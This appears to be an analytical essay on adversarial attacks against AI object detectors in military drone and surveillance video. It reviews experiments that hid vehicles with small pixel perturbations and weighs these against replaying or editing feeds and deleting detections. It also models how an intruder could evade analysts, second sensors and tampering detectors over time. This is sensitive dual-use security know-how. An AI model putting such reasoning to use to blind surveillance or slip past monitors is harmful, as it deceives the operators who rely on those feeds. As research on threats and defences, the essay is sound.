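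Two months later, news broke of a real security failure of a different kind. A routine check of the Royal Navy's K3 Scouts, uncrewed surveillance boats, found that their cameras were contacting an internet address in China. TechRadar's *Royal Navy special forces drones caught quietly sending secret heartbeat signals* calls the messages "heartbeats", a term for brief automatic signals that usually only report that a device is on. The Navy disconnected the boats from the internet, and the Ministry of Defence said it had found no evidence that anyone had compromised its data or systems. Kraken Technology Group, the British supplier, had bought the cameras from an overseas manufacturer and later admitted that its checks on where the parts came from had failed.

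This is evidence about supply chains, since neither the Navy nor its supplier fully knew what was inside the camera. Tampering at the camera reaches every later recipient of its imagery. But a server that receives data from a camera can't necessarily control it. To change the imagery, someone would have needed a way to send instructions or new software back to the camera.

### How much does the silence prove?

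None of these incidents involved a small perturbation, and neither did the best-known case of falsified sensor data, in which the Stuxnet malware replayed old readings at an Iranian uranium plant. But a successful perturbation would be hard to discover. If a detector misses a truck, its users will normally assume it made an ordinary error, since detectors also miss trucks when nobody has tampered with the feed. To detect tampering, they would need to compare the frame the model received with an untouched copy or find the intruder's software, and they might then keep the discovery secret.

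A simple calculation gives a sense of how much to infer. Suppose that intruders have used small perturbations in k separate feeds, and that each case had an independent chance d of becoming public by now. The chance that the public has heard of none is

(1 − d)^k

If d is 5 percent, which is a guess, there is an 86 percent chance that three cases would all remain unknown, but only an 8 percent chance that fifty would. For any similarly low d, the absence of known cases is good evidence against widespread use but almost no evidence against a few trials by a capable intelligence service.

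The history of interception suggests that d is not close to zero over the long run. Watching a feed doesn't change the picture, so it is at least as hard for the victim to notice as a small perturbation, but cases have repeatedly become public. US troops happened to capture laptops containing intercepted video, Snowden leaked the files from Cyprus, and Ukrainian firms advertise interception. Disclosure can take a long time, though. GCHQ's analysts in Cyprus first collected encrypted video signals in 1998, and the public learned about it 18 years later.

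Attacks using small perturbations have also had much less time to come to light than interception, which has been possible for as long as drones have broadcast video. The technique is little more than a decade old, and an intruder can use it only where a model analyzes the feed, which was unusual in military work until a few years ago. The absence of a known case is therefore a reason to doubt that the attack is common today, but it is weak evidence of how attractive the attack will be once models analyze most of the footage.

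## What happened when researchers altered live feeds?

Four experiments come close to simulating an intruder inside a working feed. In all four, the target model mostly failed once the researchers changed the pixels. However, the researchers gave themselves write access and a full copy of the target model at the start, so they didn't have to break in first.

Li, Song and colleagues attacked software that recognises human actions in video (*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, 2018). Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström put a small computer on the cable between a USB camera and an object detector (*A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, 2022). Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris trained a program to mislead simulated cars and drones through their cameras, then tried it on a miniature drone, the DJI Tello (*Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial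 Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, hid military vehicles filmed from up to 4.5 kilometres away (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, 2024).

| Study | Assumed access | Target model | Size limit | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Malware or interception on the stream; model and training data | C3D, a video classifier | 10 grey levels | 84% of clips of the chosen action misread, 88% of the rest still correct | Recorded clips |
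| Wu and colleagues | A device on the camera cable; the model | YOLO, an object detector | Adjustable | Many false boxes; no success rate | Photo collection, plus a demonstration with a camera |
| Yoon and colleagues | Malware on the guidance computer; a copy of the detector | YOLOv5 | About 13 grey levels | 79 collisions in 200 simulated runs, against 3 with no attack | Simulators, plus one indoor drone |
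| van Lier and colleagues | The camera's output; the model | YOLOv3 | 8 grey levels | Detection score cut from 0.55 to 0.07 | Recorded video |

Only the trials with the USB device and the Tello involved a live camera, and neither produced a success rate. This is normal for the field. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists 15 digital attacks on machine vision, all of which used a standard data set or a simulator. It applies the label "real-world data" only to physical attacks.

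Physical attacks have been tested more realistically than digital ones. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) opened a specially patterned umbrella in front of three commercial drones that were following a person, and the pattern drew the drones close enough to be captured or to crash. They say that earlier pixel-level attacks on tracking software were studied on offline video and were often not physically feasible.

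Reports on the four experiments differ in how much weight they give to the problem of access. Wu and colleagues write that their attack does not assume access to the detection system. It doesn't need access to the computer's operating system, but somebody still has to fit the device to the cable and know the detector's parameters. Van Lier and colleagues are more cautious, and think a white-box attack on a military system would probably fail, given encryption, access controls and physical security. They study it because the damage could be severe if one succeeded.

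### Keeping up with the video

An ordinary attack computes a new perturbation for every image, but live video leaves only about 33 milliseconds per frame. When Yoon and colleagues tested this method as a baseline, it took about a second to run 20 steps on each image, and about 30 more frames arrived in that time.

Their own method does the slow computation during training, so that a neural network can then produce the perturbation for each new frame in a single pass. The simulated vehicles follow an object by keeping the detector's box centred in the picture and at a steady size. The attacker's program learns to erase the true box and make the detector draw a false one elsewhere, so the vehicle steers towards a place where the object isn't. The full version also learns when to alter the picture, which makes the attack harder to notice.

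| Simulated task (50 runs each) | Collisions, no attack | Collisions, frame by frame | Collisions, full learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone approaching a car | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Driving among cars and trucks | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Following one car | 0 | 15 | 38 |
| Following a car in traffic | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Collisions are a rough measure of success here, because the attacker's goal led directly to a crash only in the cars-and-trucks task. In the other three tasks, the program earned its reward by increasing the distance between the vehicle and its target.

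The full method attacked in only 43 to 73 percent of time steps, depending on the task. Simpler versions that attacked at every step caused more collisions in three of the four tasks: 38 in the drone task, 18 among cars and trucks, and 15 in traffic.

The Tello trial comes closest of these studies to an attack on a working drone feed. The drone sent its video over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which tracked a bottle around an office and sent back flight commands. The attack software trained on the incoming pictures for ten minutes, and the drone crashed. The attacker altered only the camera images, not the drone's motion sensors. The evidence is a filmed demonstration with no count of attempts. The malware also ran alongside the guidance system on the ground, where a real intruder might have been able to send the drone a false command instead.

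Li and colleagues avoided the time problem by computing a universal perturbation beforehand and adding it to the incoming video. C3D reads video in clips of 16 frames, so they made a pattern 16 frames long and repeated it. They then tried adding one still pattern to every frame, which worked about as well on everyday actions.

Attackers who can prepare in advance can therefore solve the problem of speed, but it remains serious for those who can't. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 video classifiers and reported average processing times of 2 to 36 seconds per video on a data-centre graphics processor.

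### Hiding one thing and leaving the rest alone

A pattern that makes every output wrong would soon attract attention. Li and colleagues give the example of a shoplifter who wants a shop's cameras to miss the theft. The shoplifter can't know in advance which frames will show the theft, so the pattern has to run all the time, and it may then cause the system to flag innocent customers as thieves.

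The researchers trained the pattern both to make the classifier misread one chosen action and to keep its answers correct for all others. In the main test, that action was applying lipstick, one of 101 actions in a standard collection of YouTube clips. An ordinary universal perturbation made the classifier misread 84 percent of the lipstick clips, but only 45 percent of the other clips kept their correct label. The two-purpose pattern was equally effective on the lipstick clips and left 88 percent of the others correctly labeled.

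That is a large improvement, but some side effects remained. With no attack, the classifier got about 96 percent of clips right. Under attack, its error rate on ordinary activity roughly tripled, from about 4 percent to 12, and someone tracking those errors might question the increase.

How well the method worked also depended on what the attacker wanted to hide. In a second collection, of hand gestures, the pattern made the classifier misread 85 percent of clips of a hand sliding right, while 81 percent of clips of other gestures were still classified correctly. A hand sliding right looks much like two fingers sliding right, so the classifier could confuse the two. Shaking a hand has no such close match, and for that gesture the version with one still pattern hid 71 percent of the target clips and left only 55 percent of the others correct.

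None of the detector tests in this group hid one type of object while leaving others detectable. Wu and colleagues mostly filled the picture with false boxes, although they note that reversing the method removes boxes. The TNO pattern made all vehicles disappear, military and civilian. Van Lier and colleagues point out that this could easily raise suspicion if the detector normally finds common objects such as people and cars, and they leave attacks on particular types of object to future work. An army would want the detector to miss tanks but still find pickup trucks, and these experiments don't show that a small perturbation can do that.

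### How small the change can be

The TNO team tested this directly on videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun, a pickup and an SUV, each driving in a circle at about 16 kilometres an hour. The recordings cover distances from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and the team used those up to 4,500. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on daytime infrared footage and then made universal perturbations with different limits.

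| Limit (grey levels) | Vehicles the detector found | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 70% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 72% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.18 |
| 6 | 37% | 0.16 |
| 7 | 21% | 0.04 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.03 |
| 11 | 2% | 0.00 |

Mean average precision scores a detector from 0 to 1, with high scores for finding most objects and drawing few wrong boxes. Wu and colleagues object to using it to measure attacks because it falls to zero both when the detector finds nothing and when it reports objects everywhere. The middle column is a better guide to whether an attack would hide a vehicle. The pattern hid nothing at a limit of 4 and almost everything at 8. The results in between are uneven (5 did better than 6), so the exact threshold probably depends on chance variation between training runs.

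The effect depends on the pattern as well as its size. Random noise with the same limit of 8 lowered the detection score by about 1 percent, and the trained pattern with its values shuffled lowered it by 16 percent.

A pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres also worked at seven other distances, cutting the detector's average score from 0.55 to 0.07. The paper's abstract reports a median reduction above 95 percent for this test, but the results for the separate distances have a median of 90 percent. At 4,500 metres the detector scored only 0.10 on unaltered images, so the pattern's perfect result there means little. A pattern trained on two vehicles cut the score on the other seven by an average of 97 percent in daytime infrared, 87 percent in infrared at night and 75 percent in visible light. In visible light the detector kept nearly half its score on one vehicle, a BTR-70 armoured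 carrier.

The studies mostly made assumptions about whether an operator would notice the changes. Van Lier and colleagues chose 8 grey levels partly by looking at the pictures. They found the pattern hard to see at 8 and somewhat noticeable at 11, and they warn that trained operators might spot even the weaker one. Li and colleagues call their perturbation "quasi-imperceptible", also based on their own inspection, and Yoon and colleagues relied on numerical measures of image difference. None of these teams reports showing the altered video to people whose job is to watch such feeds.

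The simulations also suggest that keeping the change small can force an attacker to use a more complex method. In the first three tasks, Yoon's team let the simpler frame-by-frame baseline change the images by up to 80 percent of the brightness scale, and it still mostly failed, presumably because it was too slow. In the traffic task, they held it to the same 5 percent as their own method, and its average effect on the pictures was too small to register. Above 20 percent, or about 51 grey levels, it worked as well as the learned attack.

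### How much depends on knowing the model

All four teams had access to the target model. A RAND test by Zhang and colleagues, which varied how much the attacker knew, gives some idea of how attacks perform without that access. The test used a small classifier that labeled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the cases between full knowledge and none show how much each piece of information helped the attacker.

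| What the attacker knew | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and the attacker's own training pictures were blurred | 20% |

Random guessing among the ten categories would score 10 percent, so even the worst-informed attacker did most of the possible damage. Several features of the test favoured the attacker, however, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that keeping a model secret won't protect it.

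The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels on a side. Each shows a single object, so the model never had to find a vehicle in a wide scene. The team needed to train many models quickly, so it chose a three-layer network, although much more accurate ones were publicly available. Weak models also seem easier to fool. When the team trained models on a third of the data each, the same uninformed attack cut their accuracy to between 10 and 12 percent. The uniform pictures also made it easy to build a good substitute model, as the team suspected. A real attacker would have to collect pictures of similar ground, taken from the right height with a similar sensor.

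The TNO results suggest that a pattern's effect depends heavily on which detector it was made for. Van Lier and colleagues trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each kind of footage, then tried each pattern on the other two detectors. A pattern made for daytime infrared cut the score by up to 97 percent on its own detector, but by 39 percent on the detector for infrared at night and 29 percent on the one for visible light. The pattern made for visible light reduced the scores of the other two detectors by only 7 and 2 percent.

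Most of the effect disappeared in this test even though the detector's design stayed the same. The imagery and the model's parameters changed together, so we can't tell which was responsible. For an intruder in a military feed, this test is probably a better guide than RAND's tiny pictures, since the footage and the task are much closer to the real ones. Read access would help the intruder, because copying the feed would at least provide the right footage for training a substitute model.

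### What compression, resizing and timing do to the pattern

A drone's video encoder may damage a perturbation that changes pixels by a few grey levels, and early studies of still images treated compression as a possible defence. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that resaving an image as a JPEG could undo a small perturbation but not a larger one. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that both formats restored some accuracy against two simple attacks, and that JPEG2000, which is common in satellite imagery, was more effective.

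These attackers had not allowed for compression. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) covers attacks that did and attacks that did not, against two models that detect faked faces. It used H.264, the video compression that many drones use. An attack made without knowledge of the models succeeded on 97 and 87 percent of uncompressed videos, but did much worse on compressed ones. A white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, was designed to survive compression and still succeeded on 80 and 91 percent at a very high compression setting.

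More recent work on still pictures also found that ordinary compression is weak protection. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested perturbation limits of 2 to 8 on detectors of AI-made images. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression harmed them more than it weakened the perturbation. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that attackers who plan for compression can defeat most compression methods, except learned ones that rebuild a highly realistic picture.

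The order of compression and attack also matters. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compared changes made to an ordinary picture with changes made after compression. In one test on small images, a one-step attack left a classifier with 23 percent accuracy on ordinary pictures and 8.5 percent on compressed ones. They explain that compression removes information the classifier was using, so the picture is closer to being misclassified before the attack begins. Some of the gap may be harm that compression does to small images even without an attack.

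This favours an intruder in a ground station or data centre, who alters video after the drone's encoder has compressed it. None of the four main experiments tested the harder case, in which altered frames must pass through a drone's video link before reaching the model.

Plinskiy and colleagues cropped and resized attacked videos before classifying them, which weakened one of two attacks much more than the other. The success rate of a standard gradient attack fell only from 93 to 88 percent, while the other's fell from 88 to 25 percent. Rotating the picture reduced the rates to 79 and 17 percent. An intruder who knew which transformations to expect could choose the attack that better withstands them.

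Models that read several frames together create a timing problem for attackers. An intruder may know that C3D reads 16 frames at once but not know where each group starts. Li and colleagues showed that the best perturbation for a frame depends on its place in the group. The perturbations for the same frame in fifth and ninth place had a correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical patterns. When they shifted their two-purpose pattern against the classifier's groups, its average success fell from 84 to 68 percent on the lipstick clips and was 52 percent on the sliding-hand gesture. Training a pattern to work from any starting point brought the averages back up to 84 and 85 percent. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) lists timing misalignment among the obstacles to radio attacks outside the laboratory.

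An attack on a detector that reads one frame at a time doesn't have to line up with groups of frames, but the detector has many chances to find the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if an attack fooled a detector in 99 percent of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. By the same reasoning, TNO's detector, which still found 4 percent of vehicles at a limit of 8, would correctly box a vehicle slightly more than once a second. Both estimates assume that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so the misses probably come in long runs, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

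### Are newer models any harder to fool?

Newer video classifiers are much more accurate than C3D, but most still fail under attack. Plinskiy and colleagues attacked 19 classifiers on 100 videos of everyday actions, limiting changes to 8 grey levels. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate ranged from 50 to 77 percent, depending on the classifier. UniFormerV2, the most accurate on untouched video, fell from 87 percent accuracy to 27 percent. TAdaFormer, the most resistant, fell from 80 to 40 percent, and the successful attacks on it distorted the picture more.

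Those averages combine attacks with very different success rates. Without a defence, standard gradient attacks succeeded about nine times in ten, while two methods designed to preserve the video's appearance succeeded less than 13 percent of the time. The videos were digital files of human actions, which are very different from aerial footage of vehicles.

Some vision-language models, which describe pictures in words, are also vulnerable. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) tested Video-LLaMA with perturbations meant to protect videos from automatic captioning by making the model give wrong or very short descriptions. The perturbations survived conversion to another file format, but the test used FFV1, a lossless method that leaves every pixel value unchanged, so it doesn't show whether they would survive H.264. Halving the video's width and height was a harder test, and the perturbations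 remained effective when they had been designed to withstand it.

This evidence is older for object detectors, which matter most for military feeds. YOLOv3 dates from 2018 and YOLOv5 from 2020. Van Lier and colleagues say it is unknown how well their pattern would work on detectors that are more accurate or that combine several frames to find small objects. They add that the pattern could not affect moving-object detectors that don't use deep learning. Given the results for classifiers, a well-informed attacker could probably still find a small pattern that fools a current detector. Those results are much weaker evidence that a pattern made for one detector would keep working after its owner retrained or replaced it.

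## Why would an intruder not simply replace the picture?

In the experiments on live feeds, researchers gave themselves write access but made only small changes to the images. A real intruder doesn't have to observe that limit. Someone who can add 8 grey levels to every pixel can usually add 200, or replace the whole frame. Anyone who argues that an intruder would use small perturbations therefore has to explain why the intruder wouldn't make larger changes.

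### The argument from replacement

Write access lets an intruder send the receiver any picture at all. Small perturbations are the few of those pictures that lie within the norm bound of the true one. The best picture in the whole set must serve the intruder at least as well as the best small perturbation, because the whole set includes the small perturbations. If V(δ) is the value to the intruder of making the change δ, then

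max V(δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε is never greater than max V(δ) with no limit on δ

Limiting the size of a change can only reduce an intruder's options. An intruder would accept such a limit only if large changes carried a penalty that small ones avoid. The intruder would then maximise V(δ) − C(δ), where V(δ) is the value of a change δ to the intruder and C(δ) is its penalty. The most likely penalty is discovery by a monitor, meaning any person, program or second sensor that might notice the tampering.

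Zhang and colleagues at RAND relied on a short version of this argument when they left digital delivery out of their assessment. They assumed that the adversary would have to attack physically, because an adversary inside the US network could also do worse things. That reasoning is weak, since an intruder with a destructive option may still prefer a quiet one, and would have little reason to give up both for a physical attack such as painting a vehicle. Leaving out digital delivery makes more sense as a decision about scope, since the team acknowledged in a note that pixel manipulation opens AI systems to a large range of attacks.

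Their argument is more convincing for radar images. An adversary with a suitable transmitter might be able to add false information anywhere in such an image and hide an object from both people and AI. They concluded that it "makes no operational sense" for that adversary to add only the kind of noise that fools AI.

To compare the options numerically, the team altered Mandarin voice recordings in four ways and ran them through a program that identifies speakers.

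| Alteration | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Subtle adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Two of the three crude methods did more damage than the adversarial noise, though the comparison put the noise at a slight disadvantage because the team had computed it to fool a different kind of program, one that transcribes speech. The crude methods were also easier to detect, because the clips they altered formed clearly separate groups when the team plotted all the clips by their statistical properties. The adversarial clips were much harder to pick out. But some crude changes escape human notice. Lowering the sampling rate by just 10 percent seriously impaired the program, even though people could not hear the change.

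### Do attackers prefer ordinary methods?

Apruzzese and colleagues claim more broadly that attackers choose the easiest strategy that works, which is rarely computing gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning program detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the program could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

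A 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector suggests why researchers may misjudge what an attack requires. The organisers ranked teams by how few test queries they sent to the detector. The winners needed 320 but were the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. For a real criminal, the extra hours of skilled work might matter far more than the 288 extra queries. Apruzzese's team found 88 papers on attacking machine learning at the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

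Phishers, though, are outsiders who submit a page without access to the detector's own input, so their habits are weak evidence about someone who controls a video server. The team also qualified the claim in its title. It ended its 2023 presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* applies the claim directly to intruders, but it cites Apruzzese's paper for this, so it isn't independent support. It adds that such an intruder could slow the system down, flood it with false detections, corrupt the software that prepares images for the model, or change the model's own parameters. One work it cites altered the parameters of a face-recognition model so that the model erred only on chosen people. By contrast, the experiments on object detectors had not succeeded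 in using small perturbations to hide one kind of target and leave the rest alone.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reach a similar view in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that an attacker who knows everything about a model "probably has easier ways" to do harm. They give the example of a hospital, where changing a patient's written record takes much less effort than perturbing the scan so that a model misreads it. They rate such white-box attacks as impractical for the average company, but say that this rating does not cover particular attackers. An intelligence service inside a military network is very different from the average case. Raff and colleagues also observe that a model built to resist adversarial attacks is most likely to be useful where an intruder has already compromised the organisation's systems.

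### What else the intruder could do

Suppose again that an intruder wants to hide a truck. Small perturbations have to compete with at least four other methods.

| Method | What people see | What the model reports | What is likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the feed | Nothing | Nothing | The blank screen |
| Replay old footage | An earlier scene | No truck | Anything that should have changed since |
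| Edit the truck out | The present scene without the truck | No truck | Flaws in the edit, or another view of the road |
| Add a small perturbation | The truck | No truck | A person who looks at the picture |
| Delete the detection or database record | The truck | A truck, until the intruder deletes it | A person who looks, or a second run of the model |

Cutting the feed is the simplest option, and it may be enough for an intruder who needs only a few minutes of confusion. But it also alerts the victim.

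The Stuxnet malware used replay when it attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how Stuxnet's first version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop during an attack. The control room's screens and alarm software received the old readings while the malware closed valves and let the gas pressure rise.

Stuxnet's creators replaced the sensor data completely, with no limit on the size of the change, to stay hidden. They limited the physical damage instead. The malware monitored the centrifuges and stopped before it destroyed them in large numbers, since Iranian engineers could have traced destruction on that scale fairly easily. Langner calls this "periodical choking". In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, and he estimates that wrecking every running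 machine at once would have delayed the programme by no more than the two years he credits to Stuxnet. He inferred these intentions mostly from the code, and how much damage Stuxnet did at Natanz remains unclear.

The case weakens the assumption that replacing a feed is easier to detect than making a small change to it, but the technique doesn't transfer easily to drones. Readings from a steady industrial process look much the same from one minute to the next, so a short loop is believable. Footage from a moving drone changes constantly, and a replay would also have to match the position data sent with the video. Replay would work better on a fixed camera watching an empty road at night, or on a satellite archive, where last month's image of a quiet airfield might pass for this morning's.

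Adding or removing an object avoids that problem because the rest of the scene stays current. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained one neural network to add lung cancer to hospital CT scans and another to remove it. They gave three radiologists 70 altered scans and 30 authentic ones.

| | Cancer added | Cancer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists fooled, before any warning | 99% | 94% |
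| Radiologists fooled, after a warning | 60% | 87% |
| Screening model fooled | 100% | 100% |

With a hospital's permission, the team also placed a small computer between a working CT scanner and the hospital network, and confirmed that they could intercept and alter scans of a medical dummy on their way to the archive.

The edits by Mirsky and colleagues are probably the most serious evidence against small perturbations. They fooled both people and the model, whereas a small perturbation fools only the model, and they didn't have to be aimed at a particular model. Each edit rebuilt a block of roughly 33,000 points in a scan of about 157 million, or one in 5,000. Those points changed too much to fit within any ordinary norm bound, but almost all of the scan was genuine. An intruder in a satellite archive would be in much the same position as Mirsky's team, with a still image and plenty of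 time. Live video is harder, since the edit has to stay consistent from frame to frame.

Deleting the model's detection takes the least skill. The picture stays genuine, and the intruder needs neither gradients nor an image generator. For an intruder who can reach the detector's output, this looks better than a small perturbation in most respects. The perturbation's one advantage is that the model itself makes the mistake. If an analyst reruns the same model on the stored frame, it will find a truck whose detection was deleted, but it will miss the truck again if the frame was perturbed. An intruder upstream of the detector may also be unable to reach its output.

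### Live editing has become cheap

Until recently, an intruder would have struggled to edit a truck out of live video fast enough. *MotionStream* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that existing methods for generating video with controlled motion took minutes per clip, and cut the delay to under a second on a single graphics processor. *LongLive*, another generator from that period, produced 20.7 frames per second and clips of up to four minutes.

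Those systems invent footage, but in 2026 several teams published systems that edit a real stream as it arrives, which is closer to what an intruder would need. *SANA-Streaming* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) edits video of 1,280 by 704 pixels at 24 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* (2026) reaches 30 frames per second at a similar resolution on one data-centre processor. A criminal group, and certainly a state, could now easily afford the equipment for live replacement.

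Delay is still a weakness. *JoyAI-Video-Edit* takes 226 milliseconds to return each batch of eight frames. At 30 frames per second, the first frame also has to wait for the other seven, so it comes out nearly half a second late. *EditaLive! Unified Character Video Editing for Live Streaming* (2026), which alters people in live broadcasts, has an average delay of 0.83 seconds between batches.

Whether the delay matters depends on who is watching. *Vidu S2* (2026) points out that the same delay is more noticeable in live editing than in generation, because users compare the picture with their own actions. A drone pilot does this constantly, and a half-second delay would be obvious at the front in Ukraine, where much shorter delays already matter. An analyst watching the feed from a drone that someone else is flying cannot make that comparison and might never notice the delay.

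The quality of these edits is harder to judge. *LiveEdit* (2026) identifies unstable backgrounds as one of two main obstacles to practical use, along with delay. Its method preserves the background but runs at 12.66 frames per second, less than half the rate of ordinary drone video. A road surface that shimmers where a truck should be would reveal the edit. Developers intended these systems for uses such as broadcasting, games and augmented reality, and good results there don't show that an edit would fool someone who looks at infrared footage of vehicles every day.

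A universal perturbation still takes far less computation to run, but the intruder first has to learn enough about the target model to compute a pattern that works. An editing system doesn't require that information, and anyone can improve one using ordinary video. Progress in video generation therefore makes replacement easier every year, but it doesn't help with small perturbations.

### How long the attack has to last

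The argument that an intruder would simply replace the picture depends on replacement taking no more access or effort than perturbation, and being no more likely to be discovered. Replacing a frame usually takes less control than perturbing it, although someone who controls only part of a sensor may be unable to replace anything. Replaying footage or changing a record takes no more effort than perturbation. Live edits still take more, but the difference shrinks with each new system.

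The argument is most likely to fail on discovery, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much discovery can matter. Suppose that replacing the picture hides the truck on 95 percent of days but carries a 50 percent chance of discovery each day, while a small change hides it on 60 percent of days and carries a 2 percent chance. Suppose also that discovery ends the attack, but the intruder keeps the benefit of that day. This is reasonable because the defenders would close the way in and, as Zhang and colleagues note, could also train the model against the pattern.

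Write s for the daily chance of success and d for the daily chance of discovery. The attack is certain to run on the first day, runs on the second with probability 1 − d, on the third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. The expected number of days is

1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d

and the expected number of successful days is s/d. For an operation that stops after T days, it is s × (1 − (1 − d)ᵀ)/d.

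| Length of operation | Successful days, replacement | Successful days, small change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 2 days | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 3 days | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| 7 days | 1.89 | 3.96 |
| 30 days | 1.90 | 13.6 |
| Until discovery | 1.90 | 30.0 |

Replacing the picture works better if the truck has to stay hidden for only a day or two. The small change moves ahead on the third day, and after a month it has produced, on average, seven times as many successful days. It also carries considerable risk, which the average doesn't show. If the 60 percent is the chance that the pattern works on this model at all, the intruder gets either about 50 successful days or none.

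With no fixed end date, the small change is the better choice when

s₁/d₁ > s₂/d₂

where 1 stands for the small change and 2 for replacement. With these success rates, the small change wins as long as its daily chance of discovery is below about 32 percent. If both discovery rates stay as they were, it needs to succeed on only 4 percent of days. But if the two methods are equally likely to lead to discovery, the d's cancel and the one with the higher success rate wins, which is the argument from replacement again.

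The result depends just as much on how well the intruder replaces the picture. If a good replay or edit had a daily chance of discovery below about 3.2 percent, replacement would be the better choice over any length of time. Stuxnet's replay may well have been that good. Langner thinks people might never have discovered the first version if its creators had not released a second, which spread between computers by itself and attracted the attention of an antivirus company in 2010.

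As that history suggests, defenders often find an intruder without looking at the data at all. Let b be the daily chance that they find the malware or the break-in by other means, and m the chance that the altered picture gives the intruder away. Then

d = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)

Keeping the change small reduces only m. If b is 10 percent, a small change still gives the intruder 5.1 successful days, compared with 1.7 for replacement. If b is above roughly 45 percent, replacement gives more successful days, because the intruder won't be there long enough to benefit from stealth. Small perturbations are therefore most useful to an intruder who is already very good at hiding inside a network.

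An intruder can also wait before replacing the picture. The surprise tank attack that American officers feared in 2004 would take hours rather than months, so someone planning one could quietly watch the feed until the day of the attack and then replace the picture once. By the time anyone noticed, it would hardly matter. Small perturbations suit longer tasks, such as keeping a supply route or a missile site hidden week after week.

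Watching is valuable in itself, so an intruder can do better by changing nothing. Suppose an intruder who only watches has a 1 percent daily chance of discovery, and one who adds a small perturbation has a 2 percent chance. If a day of watching is worth more than 0.6 of a day of successful hiding, the intruder does better in the long run by leaving the picture alone. This may partly explain why the known intruders in military video, from Lebanon to Cyprus, watched for years and apparently altered nothing.

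## Which monitors would miss a small change but catch a replaced picture?

Few monitors would miss a small change but catch a replaced picture. A small perturbation makes the model miss a truck but leaves the truck in the picture, where an attentive analyst or a second model can still find it. A good replacement removes the truck, so people and models all get the wrong answer. Keeping the change small therefore helps an intruder only against monitors that check for signs of tampering but not for the truck.

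The table shows what would probably happen if an intruder hid a truck in each of three ways, without preparing for the monitor in question.

| Monitor | Small perturbation | Replay of old footage | Truck edited out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst who looks at the picture | Sees the truck | Sees an empty road, perhaps in the wrong light | Sees an empty road |
| Second model of a different kind | Probably finds the truck | Finds no truck | Finds no truck |
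| Comparison with flight data | Finds nothing wrong | Finds a mismatch if the drone is moving | Finds nothing wrong |
| Radar or another separate sensor | Detects the truck | Detects the truck | Detects the truck |
| Detector of adversarial images | Probably raises an alarm | Raises no alarm | Probably raises no alarm |
| Detector of AI-generated images | Probably raises no alarm | Raises no alarm | May raise an alarm |

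Only the comparison with flight data and the detector of AI-generated images are clearly more likely to catch a replaced picture than a small change, and each catches only one type of replacement.

The intruder loses the benefit of hiding the truck if someone finds it, and may also lose access to the feed if someone finds the tampering. A small perturbation does little to stop an analyst from finding the truck, but the analyst may well assume the model missed it through ordinary error and never suspect an intruder.

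### People watching the video

People fairly reliably notice large changes that look like noise. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) cites a user study in which more than 97 percent of participants could clearly see a perturbation once its largest change exceeded 32 grey levels. That is four times the customary limit of 8, so the figure doesn't show how many people would notice a change of 8.

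Large changes can still look realistic, though. The edited CT scans in the hospital experiment contained much larger changes, yet most radiologists missed the removal of a tumour even after being warned. An intruder who can edit that well gains nothing by keeping the changes within a norm bound.

If nobody looks at the picture, an intruder doesn't need to keep the change small to hide it from people. Man, Muller and colleagues make this point in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023) about self-driving cars, whose video nobody inspects while the car drives.

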